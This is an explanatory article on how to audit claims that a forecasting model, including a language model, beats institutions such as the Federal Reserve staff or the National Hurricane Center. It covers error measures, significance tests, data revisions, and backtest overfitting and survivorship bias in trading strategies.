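# Auditing claims that a model beats expert institutional forecasters

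## What it means for a model to beat an institutional forecaster

An institutional forecaster is an organisation or standing panel that publishes forecasts as part of its job, such as a central bank or a weather service. Researchers and companies often claim that their models beat one. To check such a claim, an auditor compares the errors in the model's and the institution's forecasts of the same events and works out whether luck could explain the difference. Economists and meteorologists developed most of the tools for this, and the same tools apply whether the model is a one-line formula or a neural network.

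Four institutions supply many of the forecasts that new models compete with. The staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, prepare projections before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates. Economists call these projections the Greenbook, and the public sees them five years later, according to the catalogue entry for the Federal Reserve's *Greenbook (FED)* data. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects forecasts from a panel of economists every quarter. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts growth and inflation for nearly every country. Every six hours, the National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and top wind speed of each tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific, up to five days ahead.

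A typical claim is that large language models forecast US inflation more accurately than surveys of economists do. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) summarises the few early studies in roughly those words, but adds that the same models had only "mild and episodic gains" over the best statistical models, so their advantage is smaller against that benchmark.

Besides the benchmark, the claim leaves several choices open. Inflation has several measures (the Greenbook data cover five). The horizon might be the current month, when much of the relevant price data is already out, or a year ahead. The period matters because a few months of rapid price rises can determine the result of a comparison that also covers ten calm years. Statistical agencies revise their figures, so one quarter can have several official values depending on the data vintage (the version of a statistic available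 on a given date). Someone also has to choose a loss, the rule that assigns a penalty to each forecast error.

### Measuring the error

Economists usually use the squared error as the loss and summarize it with the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared errors. If inflation over four quarters is 2, 3, 4 and 3 percent and a model forecast 2.5, 3, 3 and 3.5 percent, its misses are 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5 points. The squares are 0.25, 0, 1 and 0.25, so the MSE is 0.375. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so the one-point miss accounts for two-thirds of the MSE.

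Whether an MSE of 0.375 is good depends on the benchmark. A common benchmark is a naive forecast, a rule with no theory behind it, such as "next quarter's inflation will equal this quarter's". If inflation was 2 percent before the test began, that rule forecasts 2, 2, 3 and 4 percent, with errors of 0, 1, 1 and 1 and an MSE of 0.75. The relative MSE is the model's MSE divided by the benchmark's, here 0.375/0.75 = 0.5. A value below 1 means the model's MSE is lower than the benchmark's.

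A different loss can reverse the ranking. A forecaster who misses by one point four times has an MSE of 1, while a forecaster who is right three times and then misses by three points has an MSE of 2.25. Averaging the absolute errors instead gives 1 and 0.75, so the second forecaster ranks higher. Alam and colleagues also count how often a forecast moves in the wrong direction, which matters more to some users than either average.

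Meteorologists prefer a skill score, the percentage improvement over a baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

where $e_b$ is the baseline's error and $e_f$ the forecast's. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, review the hurricane centre's 2025 season this way. Their baseline for storm tracks is CLIPER5, a formula that uses past storms and the current storm's motion but nothing about the present state of the atmosphere. In the Atlantic, 48 hours ahead, CLIPER5 missed by 190.6 nautical miles on average and the centre by 53.4. The skill is therefore 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72.0%. With MSE as the error, a relative MSE of 0.5 is the same thing as a skill of 50%.

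Dividing a forecast's error by a baseline's error corrects for hard and easy years. In 2025, the centre's five-day forecasts of Atlantic wind speed missed by 20.4 knots, 50% more than in the previous five years. But the baseline's error nearly doubled, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, which suggests that the storms were much harder to forecast than usual. So the centre's skill score rose from 31.7% to 46.0%.

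A model can have a high skill score over a weak baseline and still be less accurate than the institution's forecast. One regional hurricane model, which the centre labels HWFI, had a 48-hour track error of 79.5 nautical miles in 2025, against 191.0 for the CLIPER5 baseline on the same cases, a skill of 58%. The official forecast had an error of 49.2 nautical miles on those cases.

The standard measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If three forecasts give probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first event happens, they score 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, for an average of 0.18. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The three forecasts' average is 28% lower, so their skill relative to that baseline is 28%.

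### Three kinds of test

An in-sample test measures a model's error on the data used to fit it. It is the weakest evidence, because a flexible enough model can fit almost any past data. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, notes that even reasonably good models typically forecast less well than their fit suggests, and that poorly specified ones usually forecast worse than naive rules on new data.

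A pseudo out-of-sample test withholds later data from the model. The researcher estimates the model on data up to, say, 1990, forecasts 1991, adds 1991 to the data, forecasts 1992, and so on to the present. (Some researchers drop the oldest year each time to keep the window at a fixed length.) Most economic papers that report an "out-of-sample" result mean this. It is a big improvement on an in-sample test, though Alam and colleagues cite Inoue and Kilian (2005), who favour in-sample tests because they are better at detecting a real relationship. A more serious problem is that the researcher already knows what happened. That knowledge can guide the choice of variables or starting year, and a language model may have memorised the outcome.

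A prospective test prevents leakage by recording forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, so neither the prompt nor the training data can reveal them. From 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, Alam and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the same question every hour, asking it to forecast US inflation for the current month and each of the next twelve. Prospective tests accumulate evidence slowly, however. The thousands of queries produced forecasts of the current month's inflation for only 14 different months.

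### The same information on the same day

A forecaster with more recent data will usually win, whether or not its method is better. Alam and colleagues make the general point that when one side has better information, the result reflects that difference in information. Matching the information takes care even in simple cases. The Cleveland Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, publishes a daily nowcast of inflation, an estimate of the current month's figure made before the official one appears. It keeps updating the estimate into the following month, until the official figure comes out. ChatGPT's nowcasts stopped at the end of the month, so Alam and colleagues dropped the Cleveland Fed's later updates before comparing the two.

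The hurricane centre publishes its forecast for the 12:00 UTC cycle at 15:00, but the 12:00 run of the US Global Forecast System, a physics-based weather model, is ready only at about 16:00. Comparing the two directly would use a model forecast that wasn't available when the centre had to publish. So Cangialosi and colleagues use the model's 06:00 run and shift its predicted track so that its 12:00 position matches where the storm actually was.

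They also compare forecasters only on identical cases, because the average error depends on which cases are included. The centre's average 48-hour track error in the Atlantic in 2025 was 53.4 nautical miles over all 148 of its forecasts, but 49.2 over the 135 for which every competing model was also available. A hypothetical model that averaged 51 nautical miles on those 135 would seem to beat the centre's published season average, even though the centre was more accurate on the same cases.

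A forecast's measured error also depends on which version of the data it is scored against, because statistical agencies revise economic data after first publishing them. Croushore (2005), in *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data*, gives the example of US output growth in the first quarter of 1977. The first official figure was an annual rate of 5.2%. In the data vintages of 1981 and 1982 it was as high as 9.6%, and by 2004 it was 4.9%. A forecast of 5% would have a squared error of 0.04 against the first figure and about 21 against the highest.

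Data revisions change the forecast as well as the values it is scored against. Croushore lists three ways this happens. Revisions change the numbers that go into the model, they change the coefficients estimated from those numbers, and they can change the choice of model, such as how many past quarters it uses. A backtest on today's data therefore gives the model corrections that the institution could not have seen.

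The US index of leading economic indicators shows how much data revisions can improve a forecaster's apparent accuracy. A recession began in November 1973, but in the version of the index that the Commerce Department published ten months later, in September 1974, the index was still rising steadily. The department then revised the data and, more importantly, the way it built the index. In the 1989 version, the index turned down neatly around the recession. Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch assembled the original versions in 1991 and, as McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2004) summarise their result, found that the index failed to improve forecasts in real time despite its good record on revised data. McGuckin and Ozyildirim reopened the question using growth rates and found that the index does help to forecast industrial production on real-time data, though every method still looks considerably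 better on revised data.

Economists began to collect data vintages systematically because of claims that models had beaten an institution. Croushore recalls that modellers kept announcing better forecasts than the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using data that the survey's panel did not have. He and Tom Stark, a colleague at the Philadelphia Fed, therefore built the bank's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, which preserves the data as they stood at each date from November 1965 on. They dated the quarterly vintages to the middle of the quarter, close to the survey's deadline, so that a new model could start from what the panel knew.

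In *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2001), a working paper, Stark and Croushore found that measures of forecast error can be "deceptively lower" on the latest data than on real-time data. The data vintage mattered for some questions but not all, and it mattered more when the test covered a short span, such as five years of quarterly data. Agencies revise consumer prices very little and corporate profits a great deal, so backtesting on revised data is safer for consumer price inflation than for profits.

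### The Diebold-Mariano test

Even with the data matched, a model can have a lower MSE by chance. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995) introduced the standard test for this. The test uses only the forecasts, not the method behind them, so it applies to forecasts made by a committee's judgement as well as those from an equation.

The first step is the loss differential, the difference between the two forecasters' losses on the same event. With squared errors, and with the benchmark first so that positive numbers favour the model,

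$$d_t = e_{b,t}^2 - e_{m,t}^2.$$

In the four-quarter example above, the naive rule's squared errors were 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the model's were 0.25, 0, 1 and 0.25. The differentials are −0.25, 1, 0 and 0.75, and their mean, $\bar d$, is 0.375.

The standard error of that mean measures how much the mean would vary from sample to sample. For forecasts one step ahead, it is the standard deviation of the differentials divided by the square root of their number, $T$. Here the standard deviation is about 0.52, and dividing it by 2 gives 0.26. The test statistic is the mean divided by its standard error, 0.375 / 0.26, or about 1.46. In a large sample, a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would be significant at the 5% level, meaning that two equally good forecasters would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty.

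Four quarters is a tiny sample, so the test needs the small-sample correction that the econometrician David Harvey and colleagues published in 1997. The correction lowers the Diebold-Mariano statistic to 1.26 and raises the 5% significance threshold to 3.18. Halving the benchmark's MSE over one year is therefore almost no evidence that the model forecasts better.

Longer horizons need another adjustment. A forecast made in January for the following January and one made in April for the following April both miss whatever shock arrives in the summer between. Their errors move together, and treating them as separate pieces of evidence makes the standard error too small. For forecasts $h$ steps ahead, Diebold and Mariano therefore replace the variance of the differentials with

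$$\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j,$$

where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the ordinary variance and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differentials $j$ periods apart. The sum stops at $h-1$ because the errors of a good $h$-step forecast have no reason to be related beyond that point. If quarterly differentials at a one-year horizon had correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at the first three lags, the variance would be four times as large. Eighty quarters would then carry as much evidence as 20 independent ones.

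This correction can fail in small samples, where the estimated covariances are noisy and the sum can be negative. In *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) simulated forecasts six steps ahead and found that this happened about 20% of the time with 16 observations and over 40% of the time with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative variance as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so the test automatically declares one forecaster better. Harvey and colleagues instead recommend Coroneo and Iacone's test, whose variance estimate cannot be negative. They also list four published papers that ran tests of equal accuracy on fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six steps or more, so samples this short do occur in practice.

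The test also assumes that the loss differential behaves the same way throughout the period, and one odd quarter can break that assumption. Ashley describes two models of the US wheat market that other economists had compared over 16 quarters. One had an MSE 19% lower than the other, and a resampling test put the significance level between 0.3% and 3%. But both models had made a huge error in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the advantage fell to 15% and the significance level rose to between 3% and 14%.

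### When one model contains the other

The Diebold-Mariano test can be unreliable when the benchmark is a special case of the model, a relationship economists call nesting. For example, a simple model might predict inflation from past inflation, and a larger one might add the output gap, an estimate of how far the economy is from full capacity. If the coefficient on the output gap is zero, the two models are identical.

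Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, consider the case where the output gap has no predictive value. The simple model correctly sets the output gap's coefficient to zero. The larger model estimates the coefficient, gets a value slightly different from zero because of noise in the data, and adds that noise to every forecast. Its MSE should therefore be higher than the simple model's even though the two are equivalent in principle, so an ordinary test is biased against the larger model. In Clark and West's simulations, a test that should have given a false positive 10% of the time typically did so less than 1% of the time, which suggests it would also miss many real improvements.

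Their remedy is to subtract the noise, which they estimate as the average squared gap between the two models' forecasts. In practice the researcher computes, for each period,

$$f_t = (y_t-\hat y_{1t})^2 - \left[(y_t-\hat y_{2t})^2 - (\hat y_{1t}-\hat y_{2t})^2\right],$$

with $y_t$ the outcome, $\hat y_{1t}$ the simple model's forecast and $\hat y_{2t}$ the larger model's. If the average of $f_t$ is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, the larger model passes at the 5% level (1.282 for the 10% level). The test is one-sided, since the only question is whether the extra variables help.

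A larger model can pass the Clark-West test and still forecast worse than the simple model it nests. Suppose a simple inflation model has an MSE of 1.00, a larger one that adds the output gap has an MSE of 1.02, and the average squared difference between their forecasts is 0.08. The test subtracts that 0.08, which gives the larger model an adjusted MSE of 0.94, and with enough data the result could be significant. That would be evidence that the output gap carries some information about inflation, but anyone who used the larger model still got worse forecasts. When a paper reports a significant Clark-West result alongside a relative MSE above 1, only the relative MSE bears on whether the model beat its benchmark in use. The issue arises when the benchmark is a naive rule or a small statistical model. It rarely arises in claims about the Federal Reserve staff or the IMF, because no equation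 contains their judgement as a special case.

### How many forecasts it takes

All of these tests need data, and modest improvements need a lot of it. The number of independent forecasts required is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma_d}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the true improvement in MSE and $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the loss differential. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that is really there.

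Suppose a model cuts the benchmark's MSE by 10%, a gain many forecasters would welcome, and the standard deviation of the loss differential equals the benchmark's MSE. Then $\sigma_d/\delta$ is 10, and $n$ is 28², or 784 forecasts. If the standard deviation is half as large, $n$ falls to 14², or 196 forecasts, which is 49 years of quarterly data.

Which case applies depends mostly on how similar the two forecasters' errors are. When both miss the same surprises, those surprises cancel out of the differential. For normally distributed errors with similar variances and correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the differential is about $2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the MSE. That gives the following requirements.

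| Correlation of the two forecasters' errors | Standard deviation of the differential, relative to MSE | Forecasts needed for a 10% cut in MSE | Forecasts needed for a 20% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3,136 | 784 |
| 0.87 | 1 | 784 | 196 |
| 0.97 | 0.5 | 196 | 49 |

Ashley reached a similar conclusion by simulation. A 20% cut in MSE typically needs more than 100 forecasts to be significant at the 5% level. This is lower than the 196 in the table's middle row because it is the number needed for an observed 20% cut to be significant, not for an 80% chance of detecting one. In one example, a statistical model of US share prices had an MSE 8% lower than a constant-growth rule over 96 quarters, from 1975 to 1998. The Diebold-Mariano test gave a p-value of 22%, so even 24 years of data didn't provide convincing evidence of an improvement. A 16% cut against a no-change rule had a p-value of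 6%.

Few institutions offer that many independent forecasts. The Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968, so it has only a little over 230 quarters at any one horizon, and some of those are needed to estimate a new model. The IMF forecasts many countries each year, but a global recession hits most of them at once, so 190 errors in a single year are far from independent. The hurricane centre's 148 forecasts at 48 hours were made six hours apart and covered just 13 named storms. A short test that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the model and the institution are equally good, and a short winning streak is weak evidence that the model is better. The formula also assumes that someone fixed the model before looking at the results. Picking the best of many candidates afterward further increases the number of forecasts needed.

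## Trading strategies that worked only in backtests

Finance has the largest measured record of methods that did well on past data and then worse on new data. A trading strategy is a rule for buying and selling, such as "hold a share while its 20-day average price is above its 100-day average". A researcher can test thousands of these rules on the same price history in an afternoon, keep the most profitable and publish it. Because new prices arrive every day, other people can check whether the profit lasts, and economists have done this for hundreds of strategies.

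A backtest tests a method on past events whose outcomes are already known. Backtest overfitting means choosing a method because it fits accidents of the past data, so it does worse on new data. For example, a trading rule's whole record may come from having bought, by luck, just before two or three large rallies.

### The best of many worthless rules

Investors usually rank strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk. It is the average excess return over a safe asset, such as a Treasury bill, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A strategy that beats Treasury bills by 6 percentage points in an average year, with a standard deviation of 12 points, has an annual ratio of 0.5.

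Harvey and Liu (2015) explain in *Backtesting* that multiplying a strategy's Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of periods gives the usual t-ratio. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 over five years gives a t-ratio of √5, or about 2.24. If a strategy is worthless, meaning that its true Sharpe ratio is zero, the t-ratio roughly follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 1.96 only about 2.5% of the time.

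A researcher who tries $N$ worthless strategies gets $N$ draws and reports the highest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected value of that highest draw when the trials are independent:

$$E[\max_N] \approx (1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{N}\right] + \gamma\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is about 0.577 (the Euler-Mascheroni constant), $e$ is about 2.718, and $Z^{-1}[p]$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. For 45 trials the two $Z^{-1}$ terms are 2.01 and 2.40, so the expected maximum is 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40, or about 2.24. Dividing by √5 gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 1. So someone who tries 45 worthless strategies on five years of data should expect the best one to show a ratio of 1 and then earn nothing extra afterwards.

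| Independent worthless rules tried | Expected best test statistic | Years of data at which the expected best Sharpe ratio is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.39 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 |

The maximum grows slowly but without limit as the number of trials increases, and trials are easy to run. A strategy with only seven yes-or-no settings has 128 versions, and the expected best of 128 is above 2.6.

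The same arithmetic applies to forecasts. If a rule is exactly as accurate as the benchmark, its Diebold-Mariano statistic is also roughly standard normal in a large sample. The best of 45 independent rules with no real edge therefore has an expected statistic of about 2.2, which passes the usual 1.96 threshold. The chance that at least one of the 45 passes is 68%. With 80 forecasts, and a loss differential whose standard deviation is half the benchmark's MSE, a statistic of 2.2 corresponds to a 12% cut in MSE, which is the size of gain many forecasting papers report.

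In practice the trials overlap, so it is hard to count how many are independent. Bailey and colleagues simulated 1,000 daily prices as a random walk, which contained no pattern to find, and searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule. The versions differed in the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to exit and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version entered on the 11th business day and held for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and a test that ignored the search put the chance that the true ratio was below zero at less than 1%. If the 8,800 versions had been independent, the formula would predict a best ratio of about 1.9. The actual 1.27 is closer to the best ratio expected from 100 independent trials, presumably because versions that trade on nearly the same days have nearly the same results.

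Bailey and colleagues also argue that an overfitted strategy can lose money, not just fail to make any. In their random-walk simulations, the selected strategy had an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 in the first half of the data and about zero in the second. When they forced every series to have the same average return over the whole period, the second-half ratios turned negative, and the best performers in the first half did worst in the second. The constraint guarantees this result, because a series with a fixed total has to give back its early gains. They found the same reversal in simulated series that drift back toward a long-run level, so the argument applies to real strategies only to the extent that real returns also drift back.

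### Correcting for the number of trials

The simplest corrections for trying many strategies adjust the p-value, the probability that a worthless strategy would do at least this well. If the p-value for one test is $p$, the probability that the best of $N$ independent worthless strategies does at least as well is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p$ = 0.05 and ten trials, that probability is 40%. Harvey and Liu apply the formula to a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years of monthly returns. Its p-value is 0.0008 if it was the only strategy tested, but 0.15 if it was the best of 200. In a single test, a Sharpe ratio of 0.32 would give a p-value of 0.15. Harvey and Liu call the common practice of halving any backtested Sharpe ratio a serious mistake, because the proper discount is small for very high ratios and severe for marginal ones.

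Other corrections apply to a whole list of results. Harvey and Liu take six strategies with p-values of 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06. Tested alone, five would pass at the 5% level. Bonferroni's method multiplies every p-value by six, and only one strategy passes. Holm's method multiplies the smallest by six, the next by five and so on, and two pass. Both methods limit the chance of even one false discovery. The method of Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the strategies that pass, and four pass. An investor who holds many strategies might reasonably choose this looser standard, but someone auditing a single claim to have beaten a central bank has more reason to use a strict one.

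A Bonferroni correction for 45 candidates raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 3.26. Under the assumptions that gave 784 forecasts for detecting a 10% cut in MSE, this raises the number of forecasts needed to about 1,680.

Bonferroni's method can be too harsh when the candidates resemble one another, because 45 near-copies of one rule amount to far fewer than 45 trials. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, introduced a test that takes the resemblance into account. (Data snooping is White's term for using the same data more than once to choose or test a model, a practice that White calls "endemic".) For 45 inflation rules and one benchmark, the test works as follows:

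1. For each rule, compute the average loss differential against the benchmark, and keep the largest of the 45 averages.
2. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive dates at random, with repeats, until it is as long as the real one. Use the same dates for every rule, so that similar rules stay similar.
3. In the artificial history, compute each rule's average differential again and subtract its real average. This removes any true edge and leaves only the noise. Record the largest of the 45 results.
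4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say, 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial maxima that are at least as large as the real one.

White's test can miss a good rule if the list also contains enough erratic, useless ones, which a researcher could add unintentionally. Step 3 treats every rule as if it were exactly as good as the benchmark, even those that are plainly much worse, so the erratic rules raise the artificial maxima. Peter Hansen's 2005 paper *A Test for Superior Predictive Ability* makes two changes. It divides each average by its standard error, so that erratic rules no longer dominate, and adjusts the centring in step 3 so that clearly inferior rules hardly affect the result.

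Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, evaluate the process of selecting a trading rule instead of the rule selected. The researcher puts the returns of every rule tried in a table, with one column per rule and one row per date, and cuts the rows into 16 equal blocks. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the blocks. For each choice, the researcher finds the best rule on those eight blocks and its rank on the other eight. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of choices for which that rule ranks below the median on the other eight. A value near zero means that the best rule on one half of the data usually ranks in the top half of the rules on the other.

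For the random-walk example with 8,800 versions, the probability of overfitting was 55%, so picking the past winner was no better than picking at random. Bailey and colleagues then planted a real effect by raising returns in the first five days of each month. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much above the 1.27 that came from pure noise, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%. They note that the method can't detect a backtest that used information from the future, or a change in the market after the data end. It can also give a high probability when all the trials are good, because the best of several similar strategies will often drop below the median on new data.

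The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, applies the expected-maximum formula directly. The researcher first computes a threshold, $SR_0$, by multiplying $E[\max_N]$ by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. The deflated ratio is then

$$\text{DSR} = Z\left[\frac{(SR-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-s\,SR+\frac{k-1}{4}SR^2}}\right]$$

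where $Z$ is the standard normal distribution function, $SR$ is the winner's ratio per period, $T$ is the number of periods, and $s$ and $k$ are the skewness and kurtosis of its returns. The denominator raises the bar for strategies that earn small, steady gains and occasionally lose a great deal, because their past returns tend to understate the risk.

Suppose a strategy has an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, and its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. It is the best of 100 trials whose annualized Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5. The threshold is then an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1.79, and the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is 0.90, which fails a 95% standard. If the researcher had run 46 trials, the threshold would be 1.59, the DSR would be 0.95, and the same returns would pass.

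All these methods require the number of trials, and some require the full results of each. Researchers rarely disclose either, and Bailey and colleagues write that the number is "almost never reported". Hiding trials also lowers the estimated probability of overfitting. Even an honest researcher may not know the full count, because others have searched the same data. Harvey and Liu cite at least 316 published factors (characteristics meant to explain why some shares earn more than others) and suggest that researchers may have tried thousands more.

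Keeping back the last few years of data as a final check doesn't remove the problem, because the researcher can try another strategy if the first one fails. A prospective test is more secure because the number of earlier trials no longer matters, provided that the researcher commits to one strategy. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later.

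### What happened after the backtest

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, measured overfitting among amateur and professional traders on Quantopian, a website where people wrote and backtested trading algorithms. They compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with each algorithm's performance over at least six months of later data. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Volatility and the largest past loss were more informative. The study also had a record of how often each trader had run backtests, which published papers almost never supply. Traders who had run more of them saw a larger gap between backtest and later performance, as the expected-maximum result predicts. Six months is a short period for measuring a Sharpe ratio, so noise in the later figures must explain part of why the relationship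 was weak.

Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* summarises a 2017 paper by Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez, which compared the backtests of about 215 strategies that banks sold to investors with their live returns. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73% in live trading. The drop was more than 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest, which is consistent with overfitting because a rule with more settings has more versions to choose from.

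Academic findings have lasted better. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff followed 97 variables that published studies had found to predict differences in share returns. For each variable, they measured the returns of a portfolio that bought the shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against those with the lowest. Compared with the period the original study covered, returns were 26% lower between the end of that study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication.

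McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper bound on the effect of overfitting, since nobody could yet have read the published paper. They attribute the further 32 points to investors who read it and traded the opportunity away. Only the overfitting is a close guide to forecasting in other fields, because publishing a better method for predicting hurricanes doesn't change where hurricanes go. On these figures, journals' findings about shares kept roughly three-quarters of their strength, on average, on new data from before publication, which is much better than the Quantopian algorithms or the banks' products. Quantpedia's *In-Sample vs. Out-Of-Sample Analysis of Trading Strategies* describes a study of many countries that found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States, so the 58% may not apply elsewhere.

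In *Replicating Anomalies* (2020), Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang rebuilt 452 anomalies, which are patterns in share returns that standard theory doesn't explain. They used one set of procedures for all of them and limited the influence of the smallest companies, which make up about 60% of listed US shares but only about 3% of total market value, and are expensive to trade. They found that 65% of the anomalies failed to reach a t-ratio of 1.96. When they raised the threshold to 2.78 to allow for multiple testing, 82% failed.

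Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen replied to Hou and colleagues in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023). They studied 153 factors and found that about 82% replicated in US data. Most also worked in a new dataset covering 93 countries. The results differ partly because Jensen and colleagues adjusted returns for each portfolio's exposure to the overall market, whereas Hou and colleagues' main results use unadjusted returns. Jensen and colleagues also argued that a replication rate shouldn't count a factor as a failure if it wasn't significant in the original study.

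The deeper disagreement is about whether testing many factors weakens or strengthens the evidence. The corrections above treat each new factor as another chance for a fluke. Jensen and colleagues used a Bayesian model that starts by assuming a typical factor earns nothing, then groups similar factors and uses the evidence for each to inform its estimates of the others. If a dozen ways of measuring whether a share is cheap all predict returns, each makes the others more credible, so in their model the large number of factors strengthens the evidence. This argument works when an auditor can see the whole family of results, including the weak ones, but it gives little help with a single winning model whose discarded alternatives nobody has published.

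Predicting the stock market as a whole is closer to ordinary forecasting, and the record there is worse. The target is the equity premium, the market's return above that of Treasury bills, and the naive forecast is its average over all past years. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008), Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal ran the popular predictors, such as dividend yields and interest rates, through the same pseudo out-of-sample test. Most forecast less accurately than the historical average, and much of the apparent success of many models came from the oil shock of 1973–75. John Campbell and Samuel Thompson replied the same year that many of the predictors beat the average if the forecaster rules out implausible results, such as a negative premium forecast, but the gains they found were small.

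Goyal, Welch and Athanasse Zafirov repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021, adding 29 variables from 26 papers published since the first study. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in-sample, on data that included the period in which they were first found. Of the rest, half did poorly out of sample, and only a handful held up on both tests. Most of the variables failed even though the researchers who proposed them could have read the 2008 critique and known what test they would face.

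### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the distortion that comes from examining only the methods, funds or trends that lasted. Suppose a company runs many funds whose managers have no skill, and the funds' returns relative to the market average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the company closes the worst fifth, the remaining funds will have beaten the market by about 1.75 points on average. Bailey and colleagues note that large fund groups routinely discontinue and replace poor performers, perhaps with innocent motives, and that this has the same effect on investors as hiding failed experiments.

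Mark Carhart and colleagues measured survivorship bias in US mutual funds in *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002). Leaving out the funds that had disappeared raised average annual returns by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples and by 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. A longer track record normally makes evidence stronger, but it also increases this bias because more funds disappear over time.

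Companies leave an exchange when they go bankrupt, are bought, or no longer meet the listing rules. Suppose a researcher uses the price histories of companies listed today to test a rule that buys shares after their price has halved. The test leaves out the shares that fell to zero, so the rule seems much safer than it was. Testing a rule only on today's largest companies causes a similar error, because companies usually become that large by doing well.

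Bailey and colleagues describe a fraud that uses the same principle. A manager emails a market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half that prices will rise next month and half that they will fall. Each month the manager drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and repeats the split with the rest. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and may well hand over their savings. Published forecasting records can also mislead this way without any intent to defraud. If enough people make predictions and journalists write only about those who were right, readers see the successes without the failures.

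### Language models as traders

Studies of language models as investors have repeated most of these errors. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 164 papers on financial language models from 2023 to 2025. The review considered five kinds of bias, including survivorship bias and look-ahead bias (the use of information from after the supposed forecast date), and found that at most 28% of the papers discussed each one. A language model's memory of past prices is also a form of look-ahead bias.

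*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) tested such strategies more thoroughly than earlier papers, which had typically used a few well-known shares over short periods. Its test, FINSABER, covered more than 100 shares from 2000 to 2024 and included companies that had since left the exchange. To avoid relying on hand-picked companies, it also chose shares at random, by past returns, by low volatility or with a language-model agent. The language models made daily trading decisions from prices, news and company filings, and were tested alongside simple rules and older machine-learning methods.

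FINSABER tested trading strategies based on language models over a longer period and a wider set of shares than earlier papers had used, and removed several biases at once. The advantages those papers had reported shrank sharply. The models were too cautious when markets rose, so they earned less than someone who simply held the shares, and they took heavy losses when markets fell because they were too bold. These results count against the strategies tested, but those strategies used earlier models than today's, so the results don't rule out that a newer model could trade profitably.

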